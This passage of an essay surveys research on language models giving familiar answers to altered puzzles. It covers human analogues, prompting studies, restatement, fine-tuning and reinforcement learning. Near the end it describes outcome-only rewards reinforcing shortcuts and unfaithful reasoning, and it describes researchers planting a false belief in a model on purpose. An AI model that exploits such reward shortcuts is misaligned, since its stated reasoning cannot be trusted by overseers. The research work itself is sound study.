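People fall back on familiar solutions too. The psychologist Abraham Luchins reported the classic demonstration of the Einstellung effect in 1942. Each of his problems gives you three jars of different sizes and asks you to measure out an amount of water. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the largest and pouring off the others, one of them twice:

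127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems that all work this way, you get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and have to measure 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people without that practice nearly always found the short one.

The practised method still works on that problem and is only inefficient, so using it isn't a familiar-answer error. Luchins also gave a closer example, in which the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, but the correct solution is 28 − 3. Many people who had practised the method failed to solve this problem.

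Human experts also fall back on familiar answers. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) showed strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the familiar win and said they were looking for a better one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the win they had already found. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter win.

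Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described the Moses illusion in 1981. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. This is probably the closest human parallel to the altered puzzles, since one word has changed and people still give the familiar answer.

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied a different failure, in which people don't use a solution they know even though it fits a new problem. They asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about a tenth of people thought of this unaided. Roughly 30% found it after reading a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers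 along different roads, and about three quarters found it when the researchers also hinted that the story might help. In a familiar-answer error, the old solution is used even though it doesn't fit, but in both cases knowing something isn't enough to make you use it at the right moment.

These experiments weaken one step in Sotala's argument. Chess masters can reason about new positions and still get stuck on familiar ideas, so when a model mistakenly gives a familiar answer, that doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a general ability. How often the errors happen and whether a second look is enough to correct them matter more.

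The likeness is much weaker evidence that people and models make these errors for the same reason. Luchins created the habit in a few minutes with a handful of practice problems, while a model's habits come mostly from extensive training. Attempts to create a similar habit within a prompt have produced little evidence of one. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), worked examples made Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o more accurate at maths but didn't change how many steps they took. The paper still reports signs of a mental set, because models need several steps for problems that people can solve in one. But models may need those steps even without a habit, so this doesn't show that the examples created one.

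Models might also have picked up some of these errors from us. Song and colleagues list human biases in the training text as one source of biases in models, and a system that learned to imitate our mistakes could look as if it shared our psychology. Any system that saves effort by reusing old solutions will also sometimes reuse one where it doesn't fit. To argue for a shared cause, researchers would have to show that the same edits mislead both people and models, and that the same changes help both recover.

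## Prompts, warnings and longer reasoning

Changing a prompt doesn't change the model, so if a model fails a problem and then solves it under new instructions that don't give the answer away, it already had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it. Experiments with prompts are therefore a fairly direct test of Sotala's revised view that models might only need to prompt themselves to look for mistakes. If a general instruction to check fixes the errors, training only has to teach a model to check without being told.

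### Stating the task before answering

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. In the question, the car wash was 100 metres away.

| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user | 6 |
| Adviser, plus a four-step framework | 17 |
| Adviser, framework and facts | 19 |
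| All of these, plus a note about a recent road trip | 20 |

The framework, called STAR, comes from job-interview advice. It makes the model set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. STAR doesn't mention cars, whereas the added facts included that the user was at home and her car was in the driveway. Yet the model gave 17 right answers with STAR and only 6 with the facts, so a lack of information can't have been the main obstacle. Writing more wasn't enough either, since the model gave longer replies as an expert adviser but never got the answer right.

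When the model used the framework without the facts, its task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and about the person in the three wrong ones. Jo thinks that once the model has written that the car must get there, the rest of the answer follows. That fits the evidence that early text constrains what comes later. But a model that was already likely to recommend driving would also be more likely to write about the car. To separate the two explanations, you could supply each version of the task line and let the model continue from it.

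Jo worked alone and tested one question on one model. With 20 trials per condition, the gap between 6 and 17 is unlikely to be chance, but the steps from 17 to 19 to 20 easily could be. Jo also reports that the framework made mistakes harder to correct, but the model made only four mistakes with the framework, too few to show much. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected two of those four, compared with 53 of the 54 it had made without the framework.

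### The same framework in a longer prompt

In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its extended reasoning off. With the short prompt (adviser and framework), the model chose driving in all 20 trials and in 100 more. Jo then put the framework inside the more than 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. The model got none of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another, even though the long prompt's task step included a request for "the goal or constraint" and the short prompt's didn't.

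Jo attributes the failure to the model answering before it reasoned. The long prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics". In a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and only then wrote that you have to drive the car there.

The 40 main trials fit this explanation less well. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned the requirement at any point. With the second, seven did, but only two of those seven recommended driving. An early "walk" may have steered the rest of the reply away from the car, but the limit of 30 to 60 words or the instruction to answer as a job candidate could also have done so. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so it's unclear how much of its perfect score came from the framework. The follow-up does show that a prompt that works well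 on its own can fail inside a longer one.

### Warning the model

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a blunter method on their altered puzzles. They told five open models to read each puzzle twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. They also told the models not to use memorised solutions, make assumptions about missing facts or rely on "standard" interpretations that the puzzle didn't state, and to say so if information was missing.

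All five models improved a little. Llama 3.1 solved 7 more of the 149 puzzles (30.9% to 35.6%) and InternLM 15 more (26.8% to 36.9%). Qwen 2.5 was still the best, going from 49.7% to 56.4%. The gains are about as modest as the 5 points that models recovered on RoR-Bench when told to take the wording literally.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report how this prompt affects performance on the original puzzles, where the memorised solution is right. If it merely makes models avoid famous answers, they might do better on the altered puzzles and worse on the originals. The team also kept strengthening the prompt after seeing models fail, so it may work better on these puzzles than on new ones.

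A model can also explain away a warning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle that resembles the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated this statement as a typing error, though a whole sentence like that is unlikely to be one, and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

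Another example alters Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which rabbits breed and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. The altered version says the rabbits are "permanently infertile", but the model changed this to "temporarily infertile", which let it use the sequence anyway.

### Restating the problem

The rabbit example casts doubt on the popular advice to have the model first restate the problem in its own words. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* itself proposes automatic restatement as a remedy. But if the model replaces the decisive detail while restating the problem, all its later reasoning will be about the wrong problem.

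*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested restatement on 2,128 ordinary problems in maths, logic and programming. A language model rewrote each problem without seeing its answer. Some rewrites spelled out the subgoals, some removed the story to show the structure, and others recast the problem as a different kind of task, such as checking a claim. The researchers then used automatic rules, a second model and human checks on samples to screen out rewrites that changed the meaning or the correct answer.

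Eight models averaged 56.0% on the original wording of the first 1,064 problems. Counting a problem as solved if the original or any of its rewrites led to a right answer raises the average to 83.6%. Nobody could get this 27.6-point gain in practice, because you need the answer key to know which version led to the right answer.

Some of that gain also comes from having several chances. To estimate how much, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini extra attempts at the original wording. It solved 43.7% of the problems in one attempt and 54.8% at least once in six attempts. It solved 60.3% at least once when given the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% when given the original and the structured rewrites. So the structured rewrites help more than extra attempts alone. But they may also produce more varied guesses, and on a multiple-choice question, one of several different guesses is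 quite likely to be right.

A more realistic test is to choose the rewrite in advance. The researchers worked out which kind of rewrite had suited which kind of problem, fixed those preferences, and gave them to GPT-4o, which decided whether and how to rewrite each of the other 1,064 problems. It rewrote 18.7% of them and left the rest alone. Accuracy on the rewritten problems rose by 11.0 points on average, which comes to

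0.187 × 11.0 ≈ 2 points

over the whole set. Even the 11 points depend heavily on two older Llama models. Without them, the average gain on the rewritten problems is about 6.6.

When GPT-4o had to choose without those preferences, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points. One question from the first set asked how a typical person would judge what caused something at work. The rewrite turned it into a policy evaluation with extra detail, and GPT-4o-mini, which had answered the original correctly, got it wrong.

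The preferences therefore helped the system decide when not to rewrite a problem. Models got only 1.3% of the problems they had originally solved wrong after guided rewriting, compared with 13.0% after unguided rewriting. None of these tests used altered versions of famous problems, where the model rewriting the problem would be prone to mistake it for the familiar version, just like the model solving it.

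### Correcting one step at a time

A prompt can correct the particular steps a model gets wrong instead of giving general advice. Kumar and Cohen (2026) did this in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, with tasks such as finding a route across a grid with walls. The model wrote out its plan as a series of small steps, one of which was to list the moves available from a given square. A program found the first illegal move, and the researchers added the correct list for that square to the prompt. The list might show, for example, that you can move only north or south from square (3,4). After up to 60 practice problems, the researchers stopped changing the prompt and gave the model new starting points and goals.

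On an 8 by 8 grid with two rooms, DeepSeek V3 produced a legal plan in 16% of cases when it had only the instructions and a map. With the corrections, which took up about 2,000 characters, it did so in 89% of cases. The best of the other methods, a majority vote over five attempts, achieved 59%. With 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions in the prompt, the model reached the goal only 9% of the time.

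Walking through a wall is another case of a model failing to use a fact in its prompt, though it isn't a familiar-answer error. The test also penalises some over-correction, because a model that assumed there were walls everywhere would never make an illegal move but would fail to reach the goal or take a detour. With the corrections, 89% of the plans reached the goal and 77% did so by a shortest route.

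It's less clear how general the lesson was. A correction about square (3,4) applies to one particular map, and an 8 by 8 grid has only 64 squares, so the corrections may have been giving the model a map of the area near the walls. Kumar and Cohen report that the corrections can carry over to problems of other sizes, which suggests that the model learned something more general. But it still had the corrections in its prompt and was solving the same kind of problem.

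### Switching reasoning on

Reasoning before answering might help a model identify the decisive detail without a special prompt. Measuring this effect requires comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example of how comparing different models can make reasoning look harmful, although it concerns a conversational style and not problem-solving. Reasoning models scored far worse than separately trained chat models. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, it made none of them significantly worse and improved three. The 30-point lead of o3 over GPT-4o on PHANTOM RECALL also comes from comparing different models, so it may overstate the benefit of reasoning.

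Turning reasoning on has mixed effects on how often models wrongly give a familiar answer to a new problem. It helped Grok 4.1 a great deal on the car wash question but made no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the altered problems in RoR-Bench.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off on puzzles made harder by increasing their size, for instance by adding discs. On small puzzles, the model did about as well or better without reasoning, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on somewhat larger ones, but at the largest sizes the model solved none either way. These puzzles were enlarged rather than altered, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps a model notice changes. But many altered puzzles are trivial once you see the change, so the ability to carry out a longer solution helps little with them.

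A model can also reason at length about the wrong problem. The model that treated the infertile rabbits as fertile could calculate the sequence correctly for any number of months and still be wrong. In PHANTOM RECALL, Qwen 2.5 took an average of 51 steps to reach its wrong answers, and 179 in one case, while Llama 3.1 took about 5. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues think this suggests that the extra steps are often digressions. They may be right, but Qwen was also the most accurate of the open models, and they give no step counts for its correct answers.

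### More selective or only more suspicious

A prompt can improve a model's score on trick questions by making it suspect a trick in every question. Li and colleagues tested for this by running prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios and measuring the change in selectivity. Selectivity falls if the model starts applying requirements that a scenario doesn't have.

They put one of three instructions before the question: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, or break the goal down into the steps or resources it needs. A fourth told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, and to ask whether its answer would still work. They kept this one apart because it hints at the very contrast the test measures. These are the changes in selectivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

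| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down goal | Imagine it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

The first three columns contain twelve comparisons, which the researchers had registered in advance. If no prompt had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 46% (1 − 0.95¹², treating the comparisons as independent). After a correction for this, only DeepSeek R1's gain from being told to break down the goal remained significant. Most of that gain came from requirements R1 had previously missed, but it also over-corrected slightly less, so its discrimination did improve. The improvement was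 small, and R1 was already among the best models. The same instruction seemed to make GPT-OSS-120B miss more requirements.

Prompting R1 to imagine the resource absent had a very different effect. R1 chose the exceptional action just as often as before when the requirement was present, but when the requirement was absent, the rate rose from 12% to about 43%. R1 more often answered as if the requirement applied when it did not. An ordinary test, which has only questions where the requirement is present, would not have revealed this problem.

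On HOB, the team's earlier and less controlled benchmark, listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same prompt barely changed its accuracy when the requirement was present and made it over-correct about 5 points more often. Extra caution can't fully explain the HOB gain, because GPT-5.4 also improved on HOB's questions without the requirement. But the gain may partly reflect greater consistency, since the score counts only questions answered correctly all ten times.

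A prompt can raise a model's overall score while lowering its score on the questions that have a hidden requirement. Llama 4 Scout's total on HOB rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on those questions fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the whole improvement came from questions with no hidden requirement.

On this evidence, prompting one model to break down the goal can make it slightly better at telling when the familiar answer is wrong, while prompting the same model to imagine an obstacle can make it much more likely to reject the familiar answer even when it is right. Correcting single steps and restating the problem by a tested rule also seem to help without much over-correction, but on problems of a different kind. Neither Jo nor Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested their prompts on questions where the familiar answer is right, so those prompts could be having either effect.

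It is still surprising that Jo's framework worked so well when a similar instruction did so little on CORE-100. GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve, since it missed more than half of the cases where an object must be present, as in the car wash question. The answer format may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues required the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that didn't reason beforehand committed to an answer before listing or breaking down anything, as Claude did when it opened with "Walk". DeepSeek R1, the only model that clearly benefited, reasons first, but GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first and got worse, so the format can't explain everything. Running the same prompts with the choice on the last line would show how much the format matters.

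## Supervised fine-tuning on failure cases

Unlike a warning, which works only while it is in the prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself. What the model learns could range from a memorised case to a general habit of checking how a new problem differs from a familiar one.

Take the chameleon puzzle that starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, which can all turn maroon. After fine-tuning a model on that puzzle, developers would need to try four kinds of problem:

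- the trained puzzle itself
- new instances of the same template, such as 22, 22 and 31 chameleons
- other kinds of alteration, such as a river crossing where the boat can now carry everyone at once
- unaltered problems, such as 10, 14 and 18 chameleons, which leave three different remainders when divided by 3 and so can never all match

A model that has only learned to check for two equal groups would fail the river crossing, and one that now answers "yes" to every chameleon puzzle would fail on the unaltered problems.

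### Inoculation

Testing a model by training it on its failures is older than today's chat systems. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, applied this method mainly to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had built challenge sets for this task, and models that did well on ordinary examples did badly on them. One set adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, which lowered the models' accuracy even though it doesn't change the right answer.

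Liu and colleagues gave each model a small dose of training on a challenge set, then tested it on new examples from that set and from the original one. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Challenge set | Original test set | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost as good as the original | Still good | The original training data lacked variety |
| No better | Still good | The model has a basic weakness |
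| Better or not | Worse | The two sets conflict, perhaps because one contains a shortcut |

All three occurred. One of the models needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap on the "true is true" set, and it did as well as before on ordinary examples. Training on misspelt words barely helped.

The third outcome came from a set about numbers. In one example, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750, which follows. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples closed the whole gap for the same model, but its accuracy on ordinary examples fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic so quickly, and found a shortcut in the data. About a third of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and for 95% of those the right answer was "neither". A model that learned to answer "neither" whenever it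 saw these phrases would get most of those examples right, but it would get the cement example wrong.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect in reading comprehension, where a misleading sentence was added to each passage. After training on 400 of these altered examples, a model closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on altered and ordinary passages, but it did worse on ordinary ones. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, ignoring the last sentence. Only the test on unaltered passages showed that this hurt its performance.

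The other two interpretations are less certain than they look in the table. The new challenge examples followed the same template as the training examples, so a model could reach the best outcome just by learning to skip "and true is true". A model that doesn't learn from a few examples might also learn if given more.

If a hundred examples fix a failure, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was capable all along and its training data had a gap. Sotala draws nearly the opposite lesson, that an easy fix makes the failure more damning. The two views are compatible, because inoculation tests whether a model can learn from examples, and Sotala's complaint is that the model needs someone to provide them.

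### Counterexamples in language inference

Models in the same field also made a simple kind of familiar-answer error. In ordinary inference data, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. But "the doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "the actor danced". Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen collected such cases in a 2019 test called HANS. BERT, a leading language model of the time, usually answered that the hypothesis followed. It did much better after the researchers added similar counterexamples to its training data.

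The models might only have learned the test's templates. In 2020, Junghyun Min and colleagues, including McCoy and Linzen, added training examples in which the subject and object of a sentence had swapped places. BERT's accuracy on cases that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%, with no loss on ordinary examples. The gain extended to sentence constructions that the added examples hadn't used, so training on counterexamples can teach more than a template.

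In 2019, however, Ohad Rozen and colleagues pointed out that a model that improves on one challenge set may still fail on another that tests the same thing, for example with more complicated sentences. When they varied the sentence structure between training and test, they sometimes reached different conclusions from Liu and colleagues.

Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton trained models on pairs of texts that were very close to minimal pairs. They paid people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, and to make similar edits to inference examples. Models trained only on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, while models trained on both did well on both. This looks like a good way to teach a model which details matter.

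But in 2020 William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman compared training on the edited inference data with training on the same amount of ordinary data. The models trained with edited examples generalised no better, and on some challenge sets they did worse. Nitish Joshi and He He later suggested that this happens because people tend to make the same few kinds of edit. A model trained on those edits learns to rely on the details that the editors changed and may rely less on others that matter just as much.

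*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) also reports a drawback to fine-tuning, for inferences from tables of facts. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on altered tests but worsened them on the original ones.

All of these models are much smaller than current LLMs, and they only choose between a few labels. A modern model has learned far more about tables and word order before fine-tuning, so it might generalise better from the same examples. The two checks that exposed the problems are just as necessary for a modern model: testing it on unaltered cases, and comparing the results with those from an equal amount of ordinary training.

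### Memorising and learning together

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on more recent models, using puzzles they could generate and alter automatically. In one puzzle, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The model must work out whether each is a knight or a knave.

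If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two men are of different kinds and Oliver is still a knight. Oliver therefore tells the truth, and Jacob is a knave.

With one word changed, Oliver says Jacob is a knight. Jacob's unchanged statement still implies that Oliver is a knight. Oliver is still telling the truth, so Jacob is now a knight too.

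The answer changes but the method still works, as in the milder of MATH-Perturb's two edits, so the test can detect only memorised answers.

Xie and colleagues measure memorisation by how often a correct answer fails to survive such a change:

M = A × (1 − C)

A is the share of puzzles the model gets right, and C is the share of those it still gets right after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, then A = 0.9 and C = 0.6, so M = A × (1 − C) = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

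A high score doesn't prove that the model has memorised anything. A model that works out every puzzle but makes random mistakes 20% of the time would still score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones is more informative, and scores were generally higher on the training puzzles.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people. Some versions of the training data included worked steps, and others included only the answers. On the trained puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 0.5, meaning that the model solved roughly half of the puzzles as written but failed them after a small change. The models did better with changes of wording, such as unusual names or a new order of statements, than with changes to what a person in the puzzle said.

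Yet accuracy on new puzzles also rose during training. The memorisation score can rise even as a model gets better at solving changed puzzles. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of its training puzzles, and still solves only a fifth of those after they are changed. Its score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and it solves 8% of the puzzles in both forms. Later it solves all of its training puzzles, and still solves half of them after they are changed. Its score has risen to 0.5, and the share it solves in both forms has risen to 50%. These figures are invented, but Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose correct answers became more robust as its memorisation score rose.

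Training on puzzles with one number of people also generally helped with every other number. GPT-4o mini scored almost zero on eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with only the answers, it solved 52% of new ones. Memorisation can hardly explain this improvement, since there are about 10²⁴ such puzzles.

Llama improved even when every answer it was trained on was wrong about at least one person, presumably because the rest of each answer was right. GPT-4o mini didn't improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

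In the December 2025 version of their paper, Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with zebra puzzles, another type of logic puzzle. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) also conclude that a model memorising wrong labels builds on its existing reasoning rather than overriding it. So a model that shows signs of memorising after a repair may still have learned more than the single case.

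### Alterations the training didn't cover

One of Xie and colleagues' changes is much closer to a familiar-answer error. They swapped the roles, so that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. The new rules are unambiguous, and the underlying logic is identical. The fine-tuned models solved almost none of these puzzles.

By the four-part test, the training worked on new instances of the template and on other sizes, but not on swapped roles, which are a different kind of change. The models got better at solving knights-and-knaves puzzles without learning to check what the puzzle said about knights. Training may have strengthened the assumption that knights are honest, since every example rewarded it, although the models may already have associated knights with honesty. A few training examples with the roles reversed might have taught the models to read the definition, or just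 to reverse the usual roles. Xie and colleagues left the role swap out of their main analysis because they considered it somewhat adversarial.

*MatheMagic* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to teach the general skill, using mathematics problems with altered rules that the model has to infer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B either on every kind of alteration, on one kind, or on eight kinds with another held out. The model did well on its training data but largely failed on new problems of the same kinds, and it did no better on kinds it had not trained on.

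Training on many kinds of exception is the obvious way to teach a general habit of checking, and this result is evidence that it doesn't work. But the model failed even on new instances of the kinds it had trained on, so it hadn't learned those kinds and had little to transfer. The paper suggests that other training approaches wouldn't generalise better, because these results came from the setting that did best on separate validation data. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one 7-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method, especially since Xie and colleagues saw clear gains on new puzzles from a model of about the same size.

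*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares people and models on questions that look like riddles but aren't, and finds that the format prompts models to use the wrong strategy. No one has tested whether fine-tuning on such questions would reduce the problem, or whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

### From the Tower of Hanoi to finding a path

One experiment did find transfer to a different task. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls "context anxiety", in which a reasoning model stops working on a long problem and writes that the problem exceeds its limits, although it has enough room to finish. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, context anxiety accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

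To reduce it, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on written reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi from several models, some of them stronger than the one they were training. They kept only correct solutions in which the model never claimed to be running out of room. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without removing those claims. They then tested both on numbers of discs left out of the training and on a task neither copy had trained on, finding the shortest path across a grid. These are the percentages correct:

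| Task | Before training | Filtered reasoning | All correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 discs | 76.7 | 83.3 | 46.7 |
| Hanoi, 7 discs | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path, 5 × 5 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Shortest path, 7 × 7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path, 9 × 9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rise from 3.3% to 30.0% counts as transfer in the sense used here, since the training contained no grids. But the control rose to 23.3%, so most of the gain came from training on correct Hanoi solutions of any kind. The figures are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 problems per row. If so, filtering led to two more solved problems on the 5 × 5 grid. Filtering mattered much more for five discs, where the control did far worse than the untrained model.

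Igbinedion and colleagues see this as a change in the model's behaviour, not its abilities. That fits the fall in how often it gave up on seven discs, from 63% to 34%. But the reasoning in the training data came partly from stronger models, so GPT-OSS-20B may also have learned better methods.

In either case, the fine-tuning mostly transferred persistence. The standard method is right for all the test problems, because none contains a detail that would rule it out. Persistence wouldn't have helped the model that treated the infertile rabbits as fertile. But the experiment does show that fine-tuning on one puzzle can change how a model works on another, and a general habit of checking would also require such transfer.

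### Repeating a small set of examples

Few failures have been published, so developers training on them may have to repeat the same few hundred examples many times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, found that such repetition can cause damage that only appears later.

Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to competition maths problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. After further training on ordinary non-maths instructions, the copy trained once on each solution still scored 94.8%, but the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%. Harsher further training reduced the repeated-solution copy's score to 59.3% or lower.

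The repeated wording caused the loss. A third copy was trained on the same few problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time, and it lost no accuracy. Five small updates of reasoning training were enough to restore almost all of the lost accuracy.

These were ordinary problems that the model could already solve, so the result may not apply to a repair that teaches something new. But it gives developers a reason to vary the solutions in a small repair set, and to repeat the four-part test after any later training, because a repair that seems to work at first might not last.

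### A correction that teaches the wrong rule

Correct examples can also teach a model something false if they all come from cases where the old answer fails. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, gave a model a misreading on purpose and then tried to train it away. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most 7" as "below 7". In each round after that, the model wrote counting tasks, tried each one eight times, and trained on the attempts that matched an answer key. The key came from a copy of the model without the misreading. (When the key came from the model's own programs, it contained the same mistake, and the model never improved.)

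In the list 4, 7, 7, 9, 12, three numbers are at most 7. A model that misreads "at most 7" as "less than 7" leaves out both sevens and answers one. To correct this error, a fine-tuning example has to teach the model to count the sevens.

If the question instead asks how many are at most 8, the answer is still three, and the misreading also gives three because the list has no 8 to leave out. But from the correction, a model could have learned to count everything up to and including the limit, which is correct, or everything up to the nearest number in the list at or above the limit. Both rules give three when the limit is 7, but when it is 8, the wrong rule also counts the 9.

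| Question | Right answer | Old misreading | Wrong new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many are at most 7? | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| How many are at most 8? | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The model moved towards the wrong rule. When the limit was in the list, its accuracy rose from 3–5% to 23–58% after three rounds, across four runs. But on lists without the limit, the share of answers that counted too many rose from 1–7% to 18–38%. In one answer, it listed 17 among the prices of at most 16. It overcounted most often when the next number was just above the limit and never when no number exceeded the limit, so it hadn't simply learned to add one.

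Chauhan and colleagues continued one run for six rounds. Accuracy with the limit in the list reached 88%, which looks like an almost complete repair. Meanwhile, the number of right answers on 50 lists without the limit fell from 37 to 23. That is a gain of about 85 percentage points on one kind of list and a loss of 28 on the other, so the repair is worth having only if the limit appears in at least

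28 / (85 + 28) ≈ 25%

of the lists the model meets. This is a rough figure, because the two accuracies come from slightly different ways of sampling answers.

One likely cause is that only 4 of the 10,924 counting tasks in these training runs had a limit that wasn't in the list, so the two rules gave the same answer on nearly every task. Two other causes are possible. The training kept any attempt with the right final number, and about 11% of the reasoning that the researchers could check included a number above the limit but still reached the right total. The examples that planted the misreading had also always put the limit in the list. The experiment can't separate these causes.

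The obvious remedy is to train on both lists with the limit and lists without it. Chauhan and colleagues asked the model to write tasks where the limit was absent, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check met that condition. The model often stated in the task that the limit was absent, then included it in the list. So nobody has tested the remedy on this model, although a short program could write the missing lists.

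Something similar happened with mistakes that nobody had planted. In Python, the remainder of −7 divided by 3 is 2, but the model often gave −1. Adding the divisor corrects every such answer (−1 + 3 = 2). After training on correct answers, the model sometimes added the divisor even when the remainder was 0, giving 9 for −90 divided by 9. It made this mistake in 29 to 38% of its answers, up from 10% before training. The evidence is weaker here, because in one of two runs a control not trained on these corrections also made the mistake more often (19%).

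Another planted mistake hardly changed in most runs. The model had learned to count from zero, so when asked for the "first smallest" number in a list, it gave the second smallest. After six rounds of training with mostly correct answer keys, it still made this mistake 96% of the time in one run. The training used only tasks that the model had solved at least once in eight attempts. It almost never solved tasks of this kind, so it had hardly any correct solutions of its own to learn from. It could have learned from correct solutions written by somebody else.

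## Reinforcement learning and transfer to new problem types

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) might teach a broader skill than copying examples does, because it rewards anything that reliably leads to right answers, including checking whether the usual method applies. But it also rewards shortcuts that work on the training problems.

### One training step

A common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, say eight. A program gives each one a reward r, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the rest of the group:

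A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the right answers somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change these probabilities. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

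The score applies to the whole answer, so training strengthens or weakens good and bad steps alike. When o1 used remainders to conclude that all the chameleons could turn maroon, its answer was right but its argument didn't support it. A check on the final answer would have rewarded that argument. Training on puzzles can make this problem worse. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), which covers models that read images, notes that reasoning can become less consistent with the answer while rewards keep rising.

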